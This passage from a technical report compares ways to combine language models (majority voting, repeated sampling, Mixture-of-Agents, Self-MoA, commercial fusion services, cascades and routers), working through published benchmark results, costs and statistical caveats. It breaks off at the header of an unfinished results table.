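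The saving depends on how well disagreement reveals errors. Suppose a buyer wants 85% accuracy, 10.2 points more than GPT-5-nano provides. Sending a random question to Opus raises the expected accuracy on it from 74.8% to 92.1%, so the buyer would have to send 10.2/17.3 = 59% of questions to reach the target. With a perfect signal, only questions that GPT-5-nano got wrong would go to Opus, and the buyer would have to send just 10.2/0.921 = 11% of all questions. This assumes that Opus does as well on those questions as on the rest, which is optimistic. When Chen added noise until the signal was little better than a coin toss, the cascade's advantage over random choice fell from 12.1 points to 1.2.

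### Testing a pool before building anything

The second section described a test by Chen that sets an upper limit on the possible gain by counting the questions that every model misses. In his own mathematics results, the best model got 276 of 330 questions right and all 67 models missed 17. The test assumes that the true rate of such shared misses is 3.0%, the lowest rate at which 17 or more would turn up 2.5% of the time, rather than the measured rate (β) of 5.2%. The best model's error rate was 16.4%, so no router, vote or cascade over that pool could beat it by more than 13.4 points.

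The test is enough to reject the vote only if mistakes cost little. Suppose one call costs one cent, a vote of three costs three cents and each wrong answer costs the buyer ten cents. To pay for its two extra cents, the vote must raise accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, which the test rules out. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, a gain of two points is enough, and the buyer has to try the vote to find out whether it gains that much.

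The 13.4-point limit is calculated as if the best model's accuracy were known exactly, but that accuracy is an estimate from the same 330 questions. The safe way to allow for this uncertainty is to use the lower end of the plausible range for the accuracy. Chen's paper suggests the upper end, which would make the limit too small. It is simpler to count the questions that the best model missed and at least one other model got right. There were 37 of these (11.2%), and the true share could plausibly be as high as 15%.

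The possible gain is smaller when the best model already scores close to 100%. On the easier mixture of subjects, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and all 15 missed the same 16 of 480 questions. The lower limit for β is 1.9%, which leaves at most 5.8 points to gain. These limits apply only if the questions are a random sample of those the system will face. A small possible gain is a stronger reason to stop than a large one is to continue.

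### Choosing members by what they add

A strong model can add almost nothing to a group that already includes a similar one. Turkmen and colleagues therefore choose models by mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Their method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the uncertainty left by those already chosen.

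Let Y be the truth of a statement, X a model's answer and E a record of whether that answer is wrong. If errors are unrelated to whether the statement is true, the value of adding model j to a committee S is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

where I is the mutual information in bits. The first term is what the new answer reveals about the truth, the second is its overlap with the answers already in hand, and the third is the overlap between the errors. The third term looks odd because it rewards shared errors, but an exact copy of a committee's only member shows why the formula needs it. If the model is right 80% of the time and half of the statements are true, the terms are 0.28, 1 and 0.72, which gives 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0. A copy adds nothing, so zero is correct. Without the third term the copy would score −0.72, worse than a coin toss, which scores 0. A method that uses only the first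 two terms therefore tries too hard to avoid similar models and picks weak ones instead.

Turkmen and colleagues tested this on 4,183 medical exam questions. They turned each question into two true-or-false queries, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and had twelve models reply. They used 80% of the queries to estimate the information terms. On the remaining 20%, the system looked up how often the correct answer had previously been "true" for each pattern of replies and answered accordingly.

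With five members, the information method made errors on 16.3% of queries, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI, whereas the information method chose two from OpenAI and one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. Without the third term, the method soon added models that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

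The gain over a single model was small. An ensemble that used five calls was right 83.7% of the time, about 0.6 points more than GPT-5-chat alone, which scored 83.1% in one of the runs. On MMLU, four chosen models were right 85.6% of the time, compared with about 85.0% for the best single model. Using all 13 models lowered accuracy to 82.9%. Thirteen true-or-false replies can form 8,192 patterns, and many of these appeared rarely or never in the 8,000 queries the system learned from.

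The error floor that Turkmen and colleagues derived, given in the second section, helps explain why average members aren't enough. The hidden scores in their medical test had an average correlation of 0.55. At that correlation, a panel with an unlimited number of members, each right 75% of the time, would still be wrong 18% of the time, more often than GPT-5-chat alone. If each member were right 80% of the time, the floor would fall to 13%. Improving the members' accuracy can therefore matter more than adding more of them.

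### Does the correlation model understate joint failure?

That floor is only as accurate as the hidden-score model behind it. Turkmen and colleagues tested a version of that model with a separate correlation for each pair of language models by simulating errors and comparing them with the real ones. The number of language models that failed together on a query had almost the same distribution in the simulated and real data.

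Chen found a worse fit for extreme joint failures, which matter most for a large pool. On competition mathematics, the version with one shared correlation predicted a β of 2.1%, while the observed value was 5.2%. Allowing every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%, and another formula, which makes extreme joint failures more likely, gave 2.6%.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis made the gap look far larger because it used the wrong correlation. The formula needs the correlation between the models' hidden scores (0.78), but that version used the correlation between their right-or-wrong results (0.53). Its prediction was 0.16%, about 32 times too low, while the corrected prediction is about 2.5 times too low. Anyone repeating the calculation from published correlations could easily make the same mistake.

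Both results can be true, because the pools differ in size. When Chen drew random groups from his 67 models, the prediction was exact for pairs, because it was fitted to them, but it fell further short as the groups grew. Turkmen and colleagues had only twelve models and used true-or-false queries, where a lucky guess by one member often prevents a complete failure.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain too. Chen's factor of 2.5 is based on 17 questions and has a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The factor for programming is 3.1, based on five problems, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.2. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the excess in mathematics, but hardly in programming, where every problem has a correct solution. The hidden-score model is probably good enough for choosing a committee of four or five. Counting the questions that every model misses is a safer way to judge what a large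 pool could achieve.

### What a gain requires

A vote beats its best member, A, if the others overrule A rightly more often than wrongly. Anyone with marked questions can count both.

For two other members that are each right with probability b, with independent errors and yes-or-no questions, the vote beats A if

(1 − a)b² > a(1 − b)²

where a is A's accuracy. Rearranged, b/(1 − b) has to exceed the square root of a/(1 − a). This gives the 75% that B and C needed in the second section, where A was right 90% of the time. If A is right 98% of the time, they need more than 87.5%. The better the best model, the closer the others have to be. This fits the losses in Chen's unequal groups of three, and in an earlier paper Turkmen and colleagues also found that combining models helped more when their accuracies were similar.

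Shared errors make the requirement stricter. In the same example, the vote gained 2.8 points over A when B and C were each 80% accurate. Now suppose that all three models fail on the same 8% of questions, that their errors on the rest are independent, and that their overall accuracies stay the same. A is then wrong on only 2% of the questions that another model might get right. B and C rightly outvote A on about 1.5% of all questions and wrongly outvote it on about as many, so the gain disappears.

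Weighting the votes by accuracy can prevent most of the losses, but it does little to recover the large oracle gains in Chen's results. Voting relies on agreement, which counts against the right answer when only one model gives it. Recovering that answer requires another way to recognise it, which tests can sometimes provide in programming. If a user had tests as thorough as Chen's, running them on the programs from all 18 models would find a working solution to 92.1% of the problems, compared with 82.5% for the best model's single attempt. But this compares 18 attempts with one, and the best model might also have solved more problems if given 18.

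## Is it better to mix models or to ask the best one several times?

A buyer with a budget for several calls can send them all to the best model or spread them across a pool. In one of Chen's tests, where the models were close in accuracy, mixing them beat repeated calls to the best one by 2.7 points. When models differ more in accuracy, repeated calls to the best one have often done better.

### What repeated sampling can reach

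Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and a second question correctly 40% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote over repeated answers to each question is right.

| Answers in the vote | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

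Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right. It also removes occasional correct answers on questions where the model usually makes the same error. Voting therefore raises the model's accuracy only if there are more questions of the first kind than of the second.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated how accurate such votes become when the number of answers has no limit. They collected at least 80 answers to each question from 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition:

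| Model | One answer | Unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| Datarus-R1-14B | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The best model for a single call may not be the best one to call repeatedly. MetaStone and GPT-OSS were almost equally accurate with one answer, but after voting GPT-OSS was 10 points ahead, a difference of three problems. Phi-4 was 10 points behind MetaStone with one answer and overtook it after voting. A buyer who plans to use voting should therefore compare models by their accuracy after voting. The gains were smaller on some other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-30B rose only from 72.0% to 73.2%, while GPT-OSS rose from 64.2% to 72.2%.

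Individual AIME problems show why the gains differ. GPT-OSS solved one problem in only 17 of 85 attempts, yet the right answer was its most common one. On another, it was right in 14 of 85 attempts but gave one particular wrong answer more often. On a third, GPT-OSS was never right in 85 attempts and Phi-4 was never right in 160. Both models most often answered 147 instead of the correct 735, so mixing them could not have helped.

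Voting can get close to the best possible result from a given set of answers. When Komiyama and colleagues drew five answers from GPT-OSS to each problem in the 2024 competition, at least one was right 91.3% of the time. Voting chose a right answer 88.1% of the time, compared with 85.4% when GPT-OSS judged its own five answers and 79.2% when one was picked at random. With Qwen3-30B on the 2025 problems, two reward models did slightly better than voting (89.4% against 88.8%), but the difference could easily be chance.

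### When a second model changes the result

Adding a second model can change which answer tends to win a majority vote, whereas asking the same model more times only makes its most common answer more likely to win. Suppose model A answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another 40% of the time, while model B answers them correctly 40% and 80% of the time. If a system picks A with probability 57% and B with probability 43% for each vote, each vote is correct about 57% of the time on both questions. With enough independent votes, the majority would probably be right on both, while either model alone would probably get one wrong.

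| | Model A | Model B | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the first question | 70% | 40% | 57% |
| Right on the second question | 40% | 80% | 57% |
| Average with one answer | 55% | 60% | 57% |
| Average with an unlimited vote | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With a single answer, the mix is less accurate than B. With many answers, it gets both questions right, while each model alone gets only one right. This is because each model is usually wrong on one question, but the other model is usually right on it by a larger margin, so the correct answer is the more common one in the mix.

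Komiyama and colleagues also found a way to calculate the best weights for a vote over unlimited calls, where each model's weight is its share of the calls. Such a vote returns the answer with the highest weighted average probability across the models.

For each question, the weights that make the right answer win form a region with flat sides. In the example, A's weight must be above one third for the first question and below three quarters for the second. The best weights lie inside as many of these regions as possible, and standard software can find them for about ten models and a thousand questions. When many sets of weights do equally well, the method picks the one furthest from the edges, which gives the 57% in the example. It does this because a real system has a limited number of votes, so close results can go the wrong way.

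On AIME 2025, giving GPT-OSS a weight of 70% and Phi-4 a weight of 30% raised the accuracy of the unlimited vote from 90.0% to 93.3%. The gain was one problem out of 30, which GPT-OSS had solved in 16% of its attempts and Phi-4 in 30%. The weights were chosen using the correct answers, so testing them on the same problems overstates their benefit. In a fairer test, Komiyama and colleagues chose weights on the 2024 problems and applied them to the 2025 problems. The mix matched or beat its best member in 106 of the 165 possible groups of three models.

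### Five forecasts from one model or from several

Averaging numbers suits mixed pools better than voting does, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The averaged forecast, 0.75, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, always equals the variance of the forecasts, so whenever the models disagree, the averaged forecast has a lower squared error than the models do on average. It does not necessarily beat the best model, whose squared error here is 0.01.

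In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public. They scored forecasts on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best division took two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

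Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, although two others were more accurate alone. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, because its forecasts differed more from those of the other models. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other.

This supports mixing models, but doesn't fully test it against asking the best one repeatedly. The study had only three forecasts per model for each question, too few to take all five from the best model. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, also chose the best of 101 ways to divide the five forecasts among the models using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no margins of error.

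### Mixture-of-Agents

Voting rarely works for essays and explanations. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential alternative. Several models, called proposers, each answer the question. Each model in the next layer then reads all of these answers and writes an improved one. After one or more such layers, a single model, the synthesiser, writes the final answer.

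The main version used six open models in three layers, with all six in each of the first two layers and one in the last, so every question took 13 calls. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4 compared each system's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The combined system's length-adjusted win rate was 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of its six models.

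Each call in a later layer costs more than one in the first, because the model also reads six answers. At the prices and lengths in the cost section, a proposer's first answer costs 1 cent and an answer in a later layer costs 1.75 cents. Two layers therefore cost 7.75 cents and three cost 18.25 cents. The user also waits longer, because the system can't show the first word until the last layer begins.

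Wang and colleagues concluded that mixing models helped. With two layers, six different proposers scored 61.3%, while six answers from one model scored 56.7%. But when WizardLM was the only proposer, the score was 63.8%, higher than for the mix. The 56.7% matches the result for a weaker model, Qwen1.5-110B, which suggests that the six answers in the first comparison did not come from the best model.

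### Self-MoA

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared mixing models with asking the best one several times. Its method, Self-MoA, gives the synthesiser six answers from one model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for one answer from each of the six models. Both systems used seven calls and had Qwen1.5-110B write the final answer. The three-layer mix scored 65.4%, about the same as Self-MoA, but used nearly twice as many calls.

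The models in the mix differed widely in quality. On its own, WizardLM won 53.1% of its comparisons, while the six models averaged 37.3%. Replacing five of WizardLM's answers with weaker ones gave the synthesiser more variety but much worse answers to combine.

Li and colleagues also tried having Qwen1.5-110B return the most consistent answer instead of combining them all. Each system in this table again used seven calls:

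| Final step | Six different models | Six answers from WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| Return the most consistent answer | 53.8% | 60.2% |
| Write a new answer | 59.1% | 65.7% |

Writing a new answer added a little over five points in either column, and using only WizardLM added about six and a half in either row. The mix without synthesis scored almost the same as one answer from WizardLM.

The gains were smaller with stronger models. Two versions of Gemma 2 led the AlpacaEval ranking, and their scores rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0% when each combined four of its own answers. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of ten, Self-MoA scored 9.13 and the mix of models scored 9.06.

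GPT-4 graded the answers in all of these tests. It may reward the fuller, more polished style of an answer based on six drafts, even if the content is no better. Li and colleagues also ran tests with fixed correct answers, which avoid this problem.

### Three specialists

These tests used three small models: Qwen2-7B for general questions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for code and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics. Li and colleagues tried 13 ways of dividing six answers among the models. The benchmarks were a corrected version of MMLU, the MATH problems, and CRUX, where models predict the inputs or outputs of short programs.

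| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model, Qwen2-7B as synthesiser | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Six answers from the best model, which also synthesises | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Self-MoA beat every mix on every benchmark in the table. On CRUX and MATH, even a single answer from the right specialist model beat every mix. A weak synthesiser can lower accuracy. On MATH, when Qwen2-7B combined six answers from the mathematics model, the result was less accurate than a single answer from that model. When the mathematics model did the synthesis itself, it scored only 0.2 points higher than with a single answer, but its small context window limited it to reading three shortened answers.

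Choosing the best model requires knowing what kind of question is coming. Li and colleagues therefore pooled the three benchmarks and compared the mixes with six answers from the coding model, which had the highest average. Two of the 13 mixes did better, scoring 59.9% and 60.0% against the coding model's 59.7%. Both combined the coding and mathematics models without the general one. When the researchers reduced the weight of benchmarks with widely spread scores, the same two mixes led by 0.6 and 0.7 points. Sending each benchmark's questions to its specialist model gave a score of 63.8%, so a router that recognised the subject would have gained much more than any mix.

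Mixing answers from two models also did not always beat sampling one of them repeatedly when the models were about equally accurate. Qwen2-7B scored 66.2% on MMLU and Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4%. With Qwen as the synthesiser, three answers from each scored 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. The winning system still used two models, since Llama proposed and Qwen synthesised, and the WizardLM system on AlpacaEval divided the work similarly. These results are therefore evidence against mixing proposers, but a second model may still be useful as the synthesiser.

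In another test, Qwen combined 30 of its own answers in small batches. Adding more of its own answers did not reliably help, as accuracy went both up and down between 6 and 30 samples. Adding Llama's answers afterwards raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding answers from the coding model, which was about five points weaker on this test, lowered it by more than 1.5%.

### How much quality is variety worth?

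Li and colleagues estimated the exchange rate between quality and variety from about 70 sets of proposers on each benchmark. They created these sets by changing the mix of models and the temperature, then fitted the equation

accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

Quality is the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. Six identical answers count as one, and two unrelated groups of three identical answers count as two. Both measures are in standard deviations, so α and β show how many points accuracy changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

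| Benchmark | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Quality and diversity both helped on all three benchmarks, but quality helped more. On MATH, adding one standard deviation of diversity is worthwhile only if it lowers quality by less than 0.6 standard deviations (2.8/4.7). On CRUX, the limit is 0.3. These limits come from combinations of the same three models and could be quite different for other models. The three models are also small, date from 2024, and do not reason at length as current models do.

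### OpenRouter's Fusion

Commercial services have since applied the idea to much stronger models. OpenRouter's Fusion sends a question to several models in parallel, and each can search the web. A judge lists where their answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and a model then uses this list to write the final answer. The AI search company Perplexity offers Model Council, which also sends one question to several models and combines their answers.

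In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (June 2026), Thomas reported OpenRouter's own test on DRACO, Perplexity's set of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked each answer against about 39 criteria, some of which take off points for errors. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in every fused system.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
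| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% (93 tasks) |
| Fused: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| Fused: Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% |
| Fused: Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Fused: Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Fused: Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 69.0% (93 tasks) |

Fusing two Opus answers gained 6.7 points. Replacing one of them with a GPT-5.5 answer gained another 2.1, so about three quarters of the total gain came without a second model. Some of those 2.1 points may come from GPT-5.5 being slightly better than Opus on these tasks. They could also be luck. If the difference between two systems typically varies by 15 points from task to task, the average difference over 100 tasks is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way.

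The best panel beat Fable 5, its stronger member, by 3.7 points, but OpenRouter did not report a test of Fable fused with itself. If Fable had gained as much from self-fusion as Opus did, it would have scored 72%, more than any of the mixes. A stronger model might well gain less, so the result is weak evidence about whether Fable needed a different model to improve.

Fable's safety filters blocked seven tasks, and OpenRouter left these out of both Fable scores. The two scores are therefore comparable with each other but not quite with the other scores. If the seven tasks had counted as zero, Fable would have scored 60.7% and its panel 64.2%, below the three-model panel without Fable. A real panel could avoid some of that loss by using GPT-5.5's answer when Fable is blocked.

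Thomas says that a fused call often takes two to three times as long as a standard one. The panel of three cheaper models scored within a point of Fable at half the cost, although it also relied on Opus to write its answers.

The single models' scores depend heavily on the set-up. In an earlier version of the test, which Thomas (2026) reported in May in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40.6% alone and Kimi K2.6 scored 27.3%. In June they scored 60.3% and 53.7%. The panel of these two and Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 63.8% to 64.7%, even though Opus had replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the synthesiser, so its lead over its best member shrank from 21.8 points to 4.4.

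Adding a third, weaker model also brought no benefit in the May test. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5% alone, to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the score from 66.0% to 65.9%. The score rose 2.4 points on academic tasks and fell 2.7 on general knowledge.

OpenRouter sells access to the models that Fusion combines, so it has an interest in the result. Much of the other evidence is not independent either. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a similar feature but repeats OpenRouter's scores instead of measuring its own. *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* (2026) reports that a more varied panel scored 70.6% in another vendor's rerun. That vendor published its prompts and graded answers, which others can check, but it was also promoting its own fused system.

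### LiteLLM's coding tasks

In *Model Fusion*, LiteLLM, which sells software for using many models through one connection, tested fusion on agents (models that work through a task in many steps). The test used 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works through a computer's command line. At every step, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each proposed what to do, and Fable almost always combined the proposals.

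| | Fable 5 alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Total cost | $67.13 | $91.64 |
| Cost per solved task | $7.46 | $6.55 |
| Median time per step | 6 s | 30 s |
| 95th percentile per step | 55 s | 237 s |
| Median time per task | 5 min | 8 min |
| Time-outs | 3 | 5 |

The fused system took 169 steps rather than 395, which limited the extra cost to 36%. Each additional solved task cost $4.90. Fable, which both proposed and synthesised, accounted for $70.37, which was most of the total and more than it cost to use Fable alone.

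The two systems had different results on only seven tasks. The fused system solved six that Fable missed, and ran out of time on one that Fable solved. If both systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen one time in eight. LiteLLM ran each system once and calls the result directional. Scores on these tasks can vary a lot between tests. Apparently the same rule-based router solved 14 of the 21 tasks in one LiteLLM test and 11 in another, listed in LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks*.

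Fable may also have been the wrong baseline. In an earlier LiteLLM test on the same tasks, Opus 5 alone solved 16, two more than the fused system, for $19.74, about a fifth of the price. LiteLLM warns against comparing the two tests because their configurations differed. But since Opus 5 was on the panel, a fair test would have run it alone under the same conditions.

Safety filters could also explain some of the difference. Two of the six tasks that only the fused system solved were cracking an archive's password and recovering a lost password, which a filter might block. LiteLLM logged 21 filtered proposals in the fused run but does not report which tasks they came from. If filters stopped Fable on these tasks, switching to a backup model would have helped as much as fusion.

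### Separating the causes

Compared with a single call, a fused system usually does more computation, makes more searches, rewrites the answer and uses different models. Measuring the effect of each difference requires a separate comparison. In this table, A is the best single model, and B and C are the other models in the system.

| Effect | Comparison | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | A with its normal limit, and A with a limit as large as the panel's total | Search results |
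| Extra searches | A with its normal search limit, and A with the panel's total | Reasoning limit |
| More attempts | One answer from A, and the one a judge picks from three | Search results for each attempt |
| Synthesis | A judge's pick from three answers, and a new answer based on the same three | The answers, and the model that picks or writes |
| Different models | Three answers from A, and one each from A, B and C | Synthesiser, searches and total spending |

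In OpenRouter's test of Fusion, every model had a fixed limit on tool use, so two copies of Opus could search twice as much as one. Thomas suspects that Opus alone would have scored higher with a larger limit. If so, some of the 6.7 points gained by fusing Opus with itself came from extra searching. Aitchison and colleagues avoided this problem by doing the research first and putting the results into fixed prompts.

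As explained in the second section, the synthesis comparison also needs a fresh attempt without the candidates. If B or C might benefit more from repetition, as GPT-OSS did, that model also needs to be tested with three answers of its own. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, includes two of the most important controls, a comparison of each mixed ensemble with its best member and a test of a single model given three attempts.

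Several of these tests can share the same calls. Three answers from A can serve as the judge's candidates and the material for A's own synthesis, and one of them can also serve as the single answer. Adding one answer each from B and C is enough for the mix. At the prices in the cost section, these five answers and two syntheses cost 7.75 cents per question, or about $23 for 300 questions. The judge's pick would add about $2, and runs with longer reasoning or more searches would cost extra. Sharing the calls also makes the comparison more precise, because a lucky or unlucky answer from A affects both systems.

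## Can extra calls be spent only on the queries that need them?

The fused systems in the previous section called every model on every question, although many questions needed only one call. A system can make fewer calls by choosing one model in advance, calling a stronger model only after a doubtful answer, or ending a vote early.

### Three short algorithms

A router decides before any model has answered:

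1. Estimate from the question how likely each model is to answer it correctly.
2. Subtract a penalty for each model's price.
3. Call the model with the highest result and return its answer.

A cascade decides after each answer:

1. Call the cheapest model.
2. Score how reliable its answer looks.
3. Return the answer if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, call the next model and repeat.

A vote with early stopping decides while the votes come in:

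1. Collect a few answers.
2. Work out how likely further answers are to change the winner.
3. Return the leading answer if that risk is low enough. Otherwise, collect another answer and check again.

A router adds almost no delay because only one model answers, but it has to choose that model from the question alone. A cascade answers easy questions quickly but takes longer on hard ones. In voting, collecting answers one at a time saves the most calls but is also the slowest method, so small batches are a compromise.

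### What a cascade costs and how accurate it is

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per query, a strong one costs 10, and a cascade passes 20% of queries on to the strong model. Every query goes through the cheap model first, so the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units. If the cheap model takes 1 second and the strong one 5, the average delay is 2 seconds, but the queries passed on take 6 seconds because they go through both models. A router that sent 20% of queries directly to the strong model would cost an average of 2.8 units per query, and those queries would take 5 seconds.

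Seeing the cheap model's answer first helps only if the confidence signal detects that model's errors. Suppose the cheap model is right on 80% of queries. The strong model corrects 75% of its errors and gets 1% of its right answers wrong, so the strong model alone would score 94.2%. The cascade always costs 3 units, but its accuracy depends on which queries it passes on:

| Queries passed on | Share of the cheap model's errors caught | Cascade's accuracy |
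|---|---|---|
| Only ones the cheap model got right | 0% | 79.8% |
| A random 20% | 20% | 82.8% |
| Half errors, half right answers | 50% | 87.4% |
| Only errors | 100% | 95.0% |

A cascade with a perfect signal beats the strong model because it keeps the cheap model's right answers to questions the strong model would miss. If the signal is useless, the cascade is hardly better than the cheap model and costs three times as much. In the 67-model study, Chen used disagreement between samples as the signal, which was fairly good but took five cheap calls per question.

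### FrugalGPT

Researchers used cascades to detect faces in images in the early 2000s. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied the idea to commercial language models. They trained a small model to read a question and an answer and estimate the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. They then searched for the three models and the score thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within a budget.

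In one test, a cascade of models judged from news headlines which way the price of gold was moving. It called GPT-J first and accepted the answer if its score was above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and called GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5% more accurate. It could outperform GPT-4 because, on about 6% of all headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model such as GPT-J was right.

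When the aim was only to match the best single model, the cascade cut costs by 98% on headlines, 73% on sentences from legal cases and 59% on reading questions. The 98% partly reflects 2023 prices, when GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token as GPT-J. The headline prompts were also long, with eight worked examples each, while each answer was only one word. The method also needs labelled examples that resemble the queries it will later receive.

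### One rule for routing and cascades

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, showed that the best router and the best cascade follow the same rule. For each option, the system calculates

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

and chooses the highest result. The number λ sets how much quality the system will give up to save one unit of cost. The operator raises it until the average cost fits the budget.

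Suppose λ is 0.02 and the two models again cost 1 and 10 units. If the cheap model has a 95% chance of getting a question right and the strong one 97%, subtracting λ times the cost from each chance gives 0.93 and 0.77, so the system calls the cheap model. If the chances are 40% and 80%, the results are 0.38 and 0.60, so it calls the strong one.

A router applies the rule once, while a cascade applies it again after each answer, with new estimates. Earlier cascades, including FrugalGPT, called the next model whenever the latest answer scored below a threshold, even if no later model was likely to do better. The new rule also considers how well the later models would do, so a cascade can stop when a question is probably too hard for all of them.

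Dekoninck and colleagues then removed the fixed order with cascade routing, which can start with any model, skip some, or go back to a cheaper one after a poor answer. Eleven models form 2,047 possible groups, so to save time the method rules out any group in which one model adds too little to justify its cost, along with all larger groups that contain that group.

They proved that these rules are optimal for the estimates the system has, but the estimates may be poor. To test how much this matters, they used RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from eleven models, and created estimates by adding random noise to the true quality and cost. Each score below is the average quality over a range of budgets.

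| Method | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the question | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Router | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Cascade with thresholds | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| Cascade with the new rule | 84.4 | 70.3 |
| Cascade routing | 87.3 | 74.2 |

With a lot of noise, both cascades did slightly worse than a mix that didn't depend on the question. Cascade routing did best in both cases but lost most of its advantage.

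The results on real tasks were similar. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, Dekoninck and colleagues checked each answer with the benchmark's own tests. Cascade routing scored 54.2, compared with 40.5 for the router and 38.5 for the cascade with thresholds. Users seldom have such good tests. When the estimates came from the models' own token probabilities, cascade routing beat the better of the two older methods by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Users with a weak confidence signal will therefore probably gain more from improving it than from adopting a better rule.

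### Choosing how many models to call

A cascade is slow when it has to call several models in turn. PISA-E, a method that Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, introduced in November 2026, avoids this by choosing a whole group of models before calling any of them, so they can run in parallel. It estimates each model's chance of being right from its record on similar questions, then gives a group E the score

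α × p(E) + (1 − α) × (1 − C(E))

Here p(E) is the estimated probability that more than half of the group is right. C(E) is the group's cost as a share of the cost of the most expensive group allowed. The user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on quality.

The calculation of p(E) assumes that the models' errors on a given question are independent. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and each cost 10% of the maximum. Calling all three instead of one raises p(E) from 0.8 to 0.896 and C(E) from 0.1 to 0.3, which is worthwhile if α is above 0.68. But if the models share errors that the estimates don't reflect, like the pool with misleading questions in the second section, a vote of three is right only 85.4% of the time, and α would have to be above 0.79. For α between 0.68 and 0.79, PISA-E would therefore call three models when one is better value.

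Urso and colleagues also tried a version that allowed for correlated errors, but it did no better. One reason may be that PISA-E picks its final answer by similarity rather than by vote. It returns the response closest in meaning to the others, giving more weight to models predicted to be right.

The next table shows average results on four collections of recorded model answers. "Familiar" questions are of the same types as those PISA-E learned from.

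| Questions | α | Models per query | Queries given one model | Score | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
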